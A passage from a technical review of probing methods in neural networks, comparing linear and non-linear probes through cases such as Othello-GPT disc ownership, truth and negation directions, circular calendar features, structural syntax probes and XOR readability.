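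Probes on this network classified each square as black, white or empty. Depending on the network layer, linear probes got 20.4% to 23.1% of squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% to 11.3% wrong. The paper concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and the linear probe but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the comparison with far fewer training positions, about 4,700 per square. The accuracies below are for the best layer in each study.

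| Study | Linear, black/white/empty | Non-linear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Emergent World Representations* | 79.6% | 98.3% | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Garg | 74.5% | 89.2% | 98.6% |

The player to move is the gate. For an occupied square, let c be +1 for black and −1 for white, and let g be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when c and g agree, so the network stores c·g along a fixed direction. Because black and white take turns, g is +1 almost as often as −1, and the colour signal cancels when both players' turns are pooled. A linear probe trained to detect black discs only on black's turns is really detecting "mine", so it would get the colours backwards on white's turns.

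The overall accuracy of 75% to 80% hides this cancellation because it includes empty squares, which are easy to classify. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy immediately after the first layer's attention heads. In the original study, 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that classified all of these correctly and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on 76.5% of squares. The study's linear probes did little better, at 76.9% to 79.6%. If they classified every empty square correctly, they got the colour right for only 51% to 57% of discs, which is close to chance. The same calculation gives about 53% for Garg's linear probe. Any mistakes on empty squares would raise these estimates a little.

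Garg also tested how much of the board a classifier could predict without access to the network. One classifier was given which player had placed each disc and how long ago, but did not simulate flips. It was right on 80% of squares, so the linear probe's 74.5% for colour is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. For the mine/yours labels, the same information gave 81%, well below the linear probe's 98.6%.

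The network also uses the mine/yours direction. Nanda and colleagues added it to the activations at every layer to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a network that computes ownership rather than colour. Legal moves depend on who owns each disc relative to the player to move, so absolute colour is of little use for predicting them. Othello-GPT is an example of a linear probe scoring near chance on information that the activations contain, but the non-linearity comes from labelling discs by colour instead of by owner.

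Later work largely adopted this revision. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear account as established. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which tests the claim on seven kinds of language model, describes the original linear probes as "close to random". That description fits their performance on colour but not their overall error of 20% to 23%, compared with 47% for always answering "empty".

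### Truth and negation

Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones, but a probe trained on one kind of sentence may fail on another. In an early example recounted in *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Azaria and Mitchell trained a neural-network probe on affirmative statements (those without a "not"). Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probe failed on negated statements, and concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth only in its training data.

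In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from two Llama-2 models for sets of true and false statements. The axis that separated true from false statements was roughly perpendicular to the axis for their negations. The axes for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" pointed in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

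Bürger and colleagues explain such failures with two directions. Let s be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the gate g be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation vector by

h = μ + s·t_G + s·g·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses when the statement contains a "not".

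Among affirmative statements, truth therefore lies along t_G + t_P, and among negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

A probe that uses the difference between the two class means, trained on only affirmative or only negated statements, will transfer to the other kind if t_G is longer than t_P, and rank those statements backwards if t_P is longer. If the lengths are equal, the two truth axes are at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark observed, and the probe is at chance on the other kind. But when both kinds are equally common in training, the t_P terms cancel and the difference between the means is 2t_G, so a linear probe still has a signal to learn.

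This signal is strong. Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions by least squares to activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Projections onto the general direction, t_G, separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements together. Projections onto the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, had AUCs close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A logistic regression trained on both kinds correctly classified 94.6% of statements about unseen topics. They suggest that a non-linear classifier using both directions might do better, but don't test one. They found similar planes in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Truth is therefore a case of partial loss, because pooling the two kinds of statement removes the polarity-sensitive part and leaves the general part.

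The size of the effect is hard to judge from transfer scores alone, because the wording of the statements can produce the same reversals. Garg compared Marks and Tegmark's published accuracies with those of a classifier that used only the letters and words of each statement. Chance accuracy is 0.50 in every case.

| Training statements | Test statements | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Wording alone |
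| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

A text classifier can learn that "larger than" statements are true when the bigger number comes first, which is wrong for every "smaller than" statement. The 0.07 could therefore come from a probe that tracks number order rather than a truth direction. The negated city statements reuse the city–country pairs from training with the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised some pairs gets those wrong. The last two rows are better evidence because the probes score at least 0.96 even though wording doesn't help there. These results support the idea that there is a general truth direction, which a probe can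 find once its training data cover both polarities.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. It trained linear probes on simple affirmative facts at each layer. The probes were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they began to generalise only in the middle layers.

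A simple explanation is that the product s·g represents whether the statement would be true without the "not". Early layers may have matched the city to its country but not yet applied the negation. In Leung's experiment, the combined sentiment of an adjective and its negation became linearly readable only after several layers. If t_G were zero in the early layers, truth would be an exact gated code there, and a linear probe trained on both polarities would fall to chance. But an AUC near 0 on negated statements requires only that t_P be clearly longer than t_G, so it doesn't show that t_G is zero. Even with a short t_G, the probe trained on both polarities can work if the noise along t_G is low. If t_G were zero, the ingredients problem would also apply, because a degree-2 probe could compute truth by multiplying "the fact holds" by "there is no negation".

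Two other papers examine how much the results depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and hypothesizes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. Size alone can't explain this, since the larger Llama-2 model did better than the smaller one on "smaller than" statements but worse on negated cities. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) apply an unsupervised linear probe to harmful statements and safe counterparts, some made by adding "not". One of their categories covers cases where the probe accepts both a statement and its opposite, as it would if it ignored the negation. Across 16 models, they report more consistent results for larger models and more stable results for those trained to follow instructions.

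### Two dimensions do not make a non-linear code

A feature can occupy a plane and still be stored linearly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. By this definition, the truth plane is reducible. If truth and polarity are balanced and independent, then s and s·g are independent too. Since t_G and t_P are also roughly perpendicular, the plane consists of two ordinary one-dimensional features.

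Their main examples of irreducible features are circles. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lie in order around a circle, as do the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. They found the circles by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break each activation vector down into a few directions from a large set. Editing experiments indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

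Most linear probes work on a circle. A straight line can separate any one month from the other eleven, or one half of the year from the other. But some targets can't be read this way. If the months were evenly spaced and the activations held nothing else about them, a linear probe for "odd-numbered month" would be at chance, because the odd and even months have the same centre. This is Lee and Kondor's circular parity problem with twelve points, which needs a polynomial of degree 6. Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

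### The distance between words in a sentence

Researchers studying grammar have used quadratic probes for years, usually without presenting them as an alternative to linear ones. In a dependency tree, each word except the main one attaches to the word it depends on. In "The chef cooked soup", "chef" and "soup" attach to "cooked", and "the" attaches to "chef". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, which is three for "the" and "soup".

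Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, introduced in 2019, tries to recover this distance from the activation vectors of the two words. As *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) explains, training looks for a matrix B such that the squared distance between the projected vectors is close to the tree distance:

‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The right-hand side is a quadratic form in the entries of the two vectors. The probe's output is therefore not a weighted sum of activations, although researchers often call the probe linear because B is a linear map.

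Squared distance suits trees because of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose each link has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and a word's position is the sum of the vectors for the links between it and the main word. "Cooked" is at 0, "chef" at e₁, "soup" at e₂ and "the" at e₁ + e₃. The difference between "the" and "soup" is e₁ + e₃ − e₂, whose squared length is 3, the number of links between them. Each word stores its own links linearly, and only the comparison between two words requires squaring.

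A weighted sum of the two vectors would score each word separately and add the results. It could learn that "the" is usually far from other words, but not that it is close to this particular "chef". It would therefore miss most of the target, though it might still do better than chance. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the structural probe's distances don't show what type of link connects two words or which word depends on the other. The direction is missing because swapping the two words leaves the distance unchanged.

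White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether the projected distance misses anything. A squared distance can be written entirely in dot products,

‖x − y‖² = x·x − 2x·y + y·y

so a kernel can replace each dot product. With an RBF kernel and a penalty on large weights, their probe did significantly better than the original in all six languages they tested. They conclude that at least part of the syntactic information has a non-linear form.

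The two probes have the same number of parameters, so extra capacity is a less likely explanation, but it remains possible because probes with equal numbers of parameters can differ in flexibility. The RBF kernel of a vector with itself is 1, so the RBF distance formula becomes 2 − 2k(x, y), which rises with the ordinary distance and levels off at 2. If the kernel acts on the projected vectors, the improvement might show only that activations represent long tree distances in compressed form, which would be a curved scale rather than a gate. White and colleagues speculate that their kernel works well because it resembles the way the language model BERT compares words in its attention layers.

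A newer result suggests that some grammatical relations need no quadratic form. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and probed six models, three of them language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. Linear probes identified the subject, the verb and the object with high accuracy from one vector per sentence. This task is easier than recovering a tree, since every sentence had the same structure and the probes only had to identify the word in each position.

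### Position by magnitude in small recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues report a clearer departure from linear storage in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to memorise a sequence of tokens and then reproduce it. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a single activation vector forward. "Gated" here refers to the architecture, not to a variable that reverses a feature.

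The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 activations, stored a token in the same directions at every position, but at a different scale for each. The paper compares these scales to the layers of an onion, and any single direction cuts across several layers. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 activations learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although they were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms.

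A version with one axis and tokens that are either +1 or −1 shows what such a code does to a probe. Suppose the network stores three tokens as

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃

The sign of h gives x₁. Subtracting x₁ leaves a remainder whose sign gives x₂, and repeating the step gives x₃. A recurrent network could decode the sequence this way because it produces one token at a time. A probe has to read each token in a single step. When all eight sequences are equally common, the results are as follows.

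| Token | AUC of a linear probe | Lowest polynomial degree that separates the classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1.00 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.75 | 3 |
| x₃ | 0.625 | 7 |

In this model's onion code, a linear probe's accuracy approaches chance for later tokens but never reaches it, because a larger x₃ always means a larger h when the other tokens stay the same. The earlier tokens shift the axis without reversing it, whereas food reverses the axis for country in the BlueDot network. A degree-2 probe can't read x₂ perfectly either, because the correct answer changes three times as h increases and a quadratic can change sign at most twice.

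Zhang and McCoy's formula covers both solutions that Csordás and colleagues found. They give each token a vector f and each position a vector r, multiply every entry of f by every entry of r to form a table, and add up the tables for the whole sequence. The network's activations are a linear function of this sum. If the position vectors are linearly independent, then for each position there is a vector u whose dot product is 1 with that position's vector and 0 with all the others. Multiplying the sum by u isolates the vector of the token at that position, so a linear probe can read it. If all the position vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length, no such u exists, and the formula describes an onion representation.

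They tested the formula on recurrent networks with 256 activations that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. On average, it explained about 94% of the variance in the activations. When they replaced the real activations with the formula's approximation, the networks still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time. Linear probes for the token at each position were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks, but less accurate at some positions in GRUs and in LSTMs, a related architecture. These results agree with the finding that larger networks mostly use linear subspaces, but the tests didn't include the small networks where Csordás and colleagues found only onions.

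### Which attribute belongs to whom

To interpret a text such as "Alice lives in Peru and Bob lives in France", a language model must connect each person with the right country, which researchers call binding. In *Monitoring latent world states in language models with propositional probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) read such connections with a bilinear form, which computes xᵀMy from the activation vectors x and y of two tokens and a matrix M.

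A simplified code shows why a linear probe would not work. Suppose the tokens "Alice" and "Peru" both carry a tag of +1 along a direction v, while "Bob" and "France" carry −1. A name and a country belong together when their tags match, so the target is the product of the two projections:

(v·x)(v·y) = xᵀ(vvᵀ)y

Whether two tags match is the negation of their XOR, so a linear probe on both vectors performs exactly at chance, while a bilinear probe reaches 100% accuracy.

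A linear probe therefore does perform at chance on binding in this form, but binding is a relation between tokens, not a feature of one activation vector. Each tag remains linearly readable in its own token, as singular and plural were in Lee and Kondor's agreement task. Unlike in that task, the two words occur in the same text, so the network can compare them. A transformer's attention heads do this with an expression of the same kind, xᵀMy, and can use the tags without any single token storing the answer. Showing that the network relies on the tags would still require an edit, such as swapping two people's tags and checking whether the model then attributes each person's country to the other.

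*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used a similar probe earlier. It paired an activation vector from a text about a simulated world with the encoding of a proposition such as "the door is open", and a bilinear probe classified the proposition as true, false or undetermined. Because the second vector encoded a sentence that the experimenters supplied, the probe tested whether the activations agreed with a description, not whether two tokens in the text were bound together.

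Information about a relation may also be missing from the token being probed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B descriptions of objects moving in and out of seven boxes. It trained 100 yes/no classifiers, one for each possible object, but they could not consistently read the complete state of the boxes from the final token. The model may instead store the state across the tokens that describe each move and combine it when a question requires it.

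## How common is this, and why are most features linearly readable?

Researchers found the cases described so far by looking for exceptions, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a linear probe misses a stored feature. Better evidence comes from studies that trained a linear and a non-linear probe on the same activations. In most of these comparisons, the non-linear probe performs only slightly better.

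### Linear and non-linear probes side by side

Li and Subramani probed their 25 language models across six languages for a word's base form (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Both probes identified inflection with about 0.9 accuracy or higher at most depths in every language except Turkish, where accuracy was slightly lower. The linear probe's accuracy on the base form started between 0.8 and 1.0 in English and declined with depth. In Turkish, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

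The paper describes lexical identity as increasingly non-linear in deeper layers, but its neural-network probe also loses accuracy there and is only slightly more accurate than the linear one. Either the later layers discard much of the information about the base form, or a probe with 64 hidden neurons is too narrow for a task with so many possible answers.

*Refit the Probe* used small four-layer networks and tasks for which a program can compute the right label at every position. One task is to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and another is to track how many brackets are still open. At the layers the paper treats as key, linear probes already scored at least 99.21%, so a neural-network probe could improve on them by at most 0.79 percentage points. The largest improvement was 0.75 points, but with so little room for improvement, the small gain adds little evidence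 for linear storage.

The same paper found a larger gap in the first layer of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. There, the neural-network probe beat the linear probe by 6.05 points on the bracket task, with a standard deviation of 2.11 over four training runs. The paper suggests that the encoding is partly non-linear in this layer and that deeper layers make it linear.

| Study | Target | Gain of the non-linear probe |
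| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Subramani | Base form of a word | Slight at most depths, with lower selectivity |
| Li and Subramani | Inflection | About none |
| *Refit the Probe* | Odd or even number of ones, key layers | 0.02 to 0.17 points |
| *Refit the Probe* | Open brackets, key layers | 0.06 to 0.75 points |
| *Refit the Probe* | Open brackets, first layer of Mamba | 6.05 points |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Harmful prompts | 0.04 to 1.35 points (F1) |
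| Lee and Kondor | Singular or plural | −0.2 points |

Two other papers report much bigger gaps, but they compare a non-linear probe with the logit lens rather than with a trained linear probe. The logit lens applies the model's own final output step to activations from a middle layer and checks which tokens score highest. Apart from a normalisation step, it computes weighted sums of the activations, but the weights are fixed and suited to the last layer. If a middle layer stores the answer along some other direction, the lens misses it even though a linear probe could find it.

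In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) compared the lens with a small neural network that corrects the activations before the output step. These are the accuracies at the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

| Task | Logit lens | With neural-network correction | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue a sequence | 0.711 | 0.954 | 0.243 |
| Arithmetic | 0.686 | 0.904 | 0.218 |
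| Opposites and similar | 0.512 | 0.647 | 0.135 |
| Analogies | 0.451 | 0.629 | 0.177 |
| Capitals and countries | 0.280 | 1.000 | 0.720 |

Billa interprets a large gap as a sign of non-linear encoding. A trained linear correction might have closed much of that gap, but we can't tell from these figures. On capitals, the corrected activations gave the right answer every time, while the model was right on only 60.1% of prompts, which suggests that the correction itself learned some of the answers.

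*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors. A function vector is the average change in a model's activations when the prompt contains solved examples of a task. Adding it to the activations can make the model perform the task without examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, the vector worked but the logit lens couldn't find the answer in any layer. A neural-network probe recovered the answer in five of those 10.

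Recovery was clearest for naming a word's first letter in an instruction-tuned Gemma model. The correct letter was among the lens's top ten tokens for 8.1% of words and among the probe's top ten for 91.2%, compared with 34.6% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Recovery was weakest for capitals in a Mistral model, where the share rose only from 5.6% with the lens to 11.8% with the probe. Nadaf also tried a version of the lens that rescales and shifts each activation first, but it can't mix activations as an ordinary linear probe does, so any of the five recovered answers might be linearly readable.

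In the other five combinations, no method found the answer. This is weak evidence of a hidden code, because the probes read activations from prompts without the function vector, where the model may not have computed the answer. The control probe was also necessary. For the colour of an object, the real probe's top ten contained the right answer in 82% to 88% of cases, but the control did at least as well because there are few common colours.

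### What the comparisons leave out

Every linear probe in the first table performed better than chance, but the targets are not a random sample of what networks store. Researchers tend to probe features that have a name and a labelled dataset, and that they expect a linear probe to find, so surveys leave out gated features that nobody has thought of. Researchers also often report the layer where the linear probe does best.

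The table also covers only six targets. Even if six features were drawn independently at random and a linear probe missed none of them, the true share of features that linear probes miss could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. A more informative survey would fix a long list of targets in advance, test every layer, and plant gated features to check that the non-linear probes can find them.

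The available evidence indicates that, for the properties researchers usually probe, a linear probe tends to recover nearly everything a small neural network can. At least three things could explain this.

### Networks read by weighted sums

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture forces features into linear form. An attention head copies information between tokens by multiplying activations by a matrix, and the model's last step multiplies the final activations by another matrix to score each possible next token. Both steps compute weighted sums of activations. According to the paper's theorem, any feature that the model reads through such a step must occupy the same subspace in every context.

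Suppose that, for some fixed w, w·h gives the feature's value in every context. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activations must have the same projection onto w and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it. The feature therefore lies along w in every context.

The theorem covers only features defined as recoverable by a weighted sum, so it doesn't show that every feature a network uses is of this kind. Attention heads multiply activations together to determine which tokens to copy from, and the neurons between attention layers apply a non-linearity. In BlueDot's network, 16 such neurons identify the country using a distance that no single weighted sum can measure.

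The architectural argument is stronger if we count the neurons needed to read a feature. One neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature, while a magnitude code takes at least two. At the last layer of a language model, the difference between two tokens' scores is a weighted sum of the activations, so a feature that decides between those tokens must be linearly readable by then, though it can take another form earlier. The early gap in Mamba and the return of a linear copy of country one layer after L are both consistent with this.

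Saurez and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the linear output step with a neural network in a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97. In one run, this output network was about 95% accurate on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate (chance is about 1%). In other runs, the transformer arranged the numbers around a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A non-linear output step therefore permits non-linear storage but doesn't require it. Because the circles formed without a linear output step, something else can also favour linear structure. Jiang and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, attribute linear structure to next-token training and gradient descent.

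The paper also checked whether a word such as "France" points in the same direction as descriptions of France that never name it. In Llama 3 8B, the word was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the task. The argument works best for these features because each has its own word, which the output step has to be able to score.

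### Linear reading costs more room

Capacity, however, favors non-linear reading, since a network that reads its features this way can fit them into fewer neurons. Garg and colleagues give the following full bounds for m linearly stored features, of which at most k are active at once.

| Method of reading | Neurons needed, up to constants |
| --- | --- |
| Non-linear decoder | k·log(m/k) is enough |
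| Linear probes | k²·log m is enough, and (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary |

The square comes from interference. Each other active feature adds an error equal to the overlap between its direction and the probe, so keeping the total error below ε with k features active requires each overlap to be below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, and the worst pair among m features overlaps somewhat more, so d must grow as k². With a million features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the dimensions needed by about 8 for non-linear readout and about 100 for linear readout.

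Linear reading can still be practical because, if k stays fixed, the number of features that linear probes can read grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The non-linear decoder in the comparison also has to search for the smallest set of feature values that reproduces the activations, which a single layer probably couldn't do. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and a non-linearity to a linear probe, which makes it resemble a neuron, doesn't remove the need for the extra neurons.

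Activations in a crowded layer are still a sum of fixed directions, so interference lowers a linear probe's accuracy but should not reduce it to chance, as gating can. If a network reads features non-linearly to fit more of them into a layer, we should therefore expect many intermediate linear-probe scores.

### XORs that nobody asked for

A third possibility is that language models make combinations of features linearly readable even when they have no use for them. *Compressed Computation* discusses a finding of this kind by Marks in 2024. It matters here because it would turn a gated feature into an ordinary one. In the two-axis gated code, the network stores g and s·g, and the product of those two is s. If a later layer gives this product a direction x of its own, with strength ρ, the activations become

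h = s·g·v + g·u + ρ·s·x

The last term doesn't change with the gate, so the "yes" and "no" means now differ by 2ρx, which lets a linear probe read s.

Marks paired 1,500 statements about the locations of cities with their negations, and began half of the pairs with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". He trained linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B, at the full stop that ends each statement. The probes could read the name and the presence of "not". They could also read the XOR of the two with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for it. The result was the same when the name came last, and when random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

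Computing OR would give only 75% accuracy, and Marks also ran a test that removes this shortcut. He subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative statements, so that no linear probe could read negation. If the network had stored only the two features, only the name would remain, and it predicts the XOR no better than chance. But linear probes still read the XOR well.

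The XOR signal was much weaker than the signals for the two features it combines. Negation and name appeared along the first and third principal components, but the XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. One commenter tried to reproduce the effect in a different model, using the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each feature were more than 90% accurate, but the best XOR probe reached only 75%, which a probe could achieve by computing OR instead. The commenter had low confidence in this early result.

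The strongest version of the claim, that a network makes every XOR of its features linearly readable, is hard to believe. Eight features have 255 combinations, counting XORs of any number of them, and 20 features have more than a million. Othello-GPT also seems to be a counterexample. Linear probes barely beat chance at reading a disc's colour from its activations, even though colour is the XOR of whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is, and the network very likely stores both linearly.

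### Where the XORs might come from

One suggestion was that any large network produces such directions by accident. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each of Llama's weight matrices. The name and negation remained readable, since the same word still gets the same embedding each time, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75% accuracy. In a commenter's simulation, however, random networks made XORs linearly readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one.

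Other explanations rely on what the model learned. If some attention heads carry both the name and the "not", they have to divide their attention between the two, which would change how the model computes the name and give the XOR a faint direction. Marks leaned towards a related idea, that many useful features correlate weakly with some combination of name and negation, and a probe can add these features together. Another commenter suggested that early layers compute many combinations because it isn't yet clear which ones will be needed.

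*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes one mechanism in a toy network with 100 yes/no inputs, three of which are active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. The network is trained to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. Most of the learned weights are roughly +0.1 or −0.25, so for any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. With a constant of 0.05, the groups' outputs are as follows.

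| Inputs | A (+, +) | B₁ (+, −) | B₂ (−, +) | C (−, −) | (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the XOR, which the network was not trained to compute. The same groups give the AND as 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂). The other active inputs add noise, which largely averages out because each group contains many neurons. Since an XOR needs larger readout weights than a single input, a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will usually learn the single input instead.

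This account fits the faintness of Marks's XORs, but not his failure to find them in a shuffled network. The toy network gives similar readouts even when its first layer is random and frozen, so XORs should also be readable in a shuffled Llama. XORs may be easier to read in the toy network because it has at least ten neurons for every input and the inputs feed directly into them. Marks's probes could have missed a very faint XOR, since they had only 2,400 training statements for 5,120 activations. The paper distinguishes its own case, where the inputs are distinct and neurons are scarce, from computation in superposition, where the inputs already share directions, as they presumably do in Llama.

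### Probes trained while one feature stays constant

A readable XOR helps a linear probe find a gated feature, but it can also mislead a probe for an ordinary one. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for s on data in which another feature, c, is always +1. The network stores both features and their product:

h = s·v + c·u + ρ·s·c·x

where v, u and x are at right angles and have length 1. In the training data, s and s·c are identical, so the probe has no reason to prefer one to the other. The difference between the two class means points along v + ρx. When the researcher then tests this probe on data with c = −1, the product has changed sign, and the part of the score that depends on the target is

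s(1 − ρ²)

compared with s(1 + ρ²) in training. If the XOR is a quarter as strong as the target, the probe keeps 88% of its signal. At half the strength it keeps 60%, and at equal strength it keeps nothing and falls to chance. If the XOR is stronger than the target, the probe gets the answers backwards.

Ordinary confounding requires the second feature to vary with the target. Here c is constant, so checking its correlation with the target would reveal nothing. Marks's truth probes transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's, but less well from affirmative statements to negated ones. So the XOR of truth and name is probably weak, while the XOR of truth and negation, which is the polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues describe, is strong.

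Crossing c with the target in the training data solves the problem for c, because the product then averages to zero in both classes and the difference between the class means points along v alone. But researchers can cross only the features they have identified, and Marks points out that every feature the model stores linearly poses the same risk. Linear probes often transfer to new kinds of text, though, which suggests that most of these XORs are weak.

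## Does a feature count as represented if only a non-linear probe can read it?

In both BlueDot's network and Othello-GPT, a linear probe does little better than chance at reading a feature (country in the first, disc colour in the second), while a non-linear probe does well. But BlueDot's network has to output country, whereas Othello-GPT doesn't need colour once it has computed which discs belong to the player to move. Whether either network represents its feature depends on what "represents" requires beyond a probe score, and researchers disagree about that.

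Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take three requirements for representation from the philosophical literature, none of which involves linearity. Part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. BlueDot's network would misrepresent a text about Picasso if it placed the text near the centre of the bullseye and therefore answered "country".

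### Counting only what a linear probe can read

The case for a linear standard is that a more flexible probe can do more of the work itself. A small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand illustrates this. Part of its task is to decide whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. Let each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Two neurons in the first hidden layer compute

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

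Both hidden units are 0 when the inputs are equal, and one of them is 1 when the inputs differ, so a linear probe can read equality from their sum. A linear probe on the raw inputs is at chance, because equality is the opposite of XOR. A degree-2 probe scores perfectly on both the inputs and the hidden layer, so only the linear probe can be used to tell where the network made the comparison.

But the same network needed only two neurons to make equality linearly readable, so any later part of a network that needs such a feature can extract it in one step. BlueDot's network extracts country this way in the layer after L. Lee and Kondor classify linear probes as the lowest level of a hierarchy of polynomial probes, and degree-2 probes meet the same conditions, so simplicity doesn't single out linear probes.

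But this reply only shows that a non-linearly stored feature is available to the network. The next layer could just as easily compute the XOR of any two cleanly stored features, including XORs the network has no use for. If availability were enough, the network would count as representing all of these XORs.

### Counting all the information

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the target. A probe's expected cross-entropy is never lower than the uncertainty that remains about the target once the activations are known. The best probe therefore gives the closest estimate, and restricting the choice to linear probes can only make it worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe a related motive for non-linear probes in *The Non-Linear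 Representation Dilemma* (2025), which is that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no prior reason to expect them to store features linearly.

Mutual information can't identify what a network has computed. The input text already determines whether it mentions a country, and by the data-processing inequality, no layer can have more information about this than the text does. The layers may not have less, either. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. Judged by mutual information, an untrained transformer therefore represents every property of every text at every layer.

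Mutual information is more useful for ruling a feature out. The vector s·g·v, with no separate gate term, has zero mutual information with s, so no probe can show that this vector alone represents s.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of usable information in 2020, the V-information that Ravfogel and colleagues applied to concept erasure. For a family of probes V, it is

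I_V(h → s) = H_V(s | ∅) − H_V(s | h)

where H_V is the lowest expected cross-entropy, in bits, that a probe in V can reach with the given input (∅ means no input).

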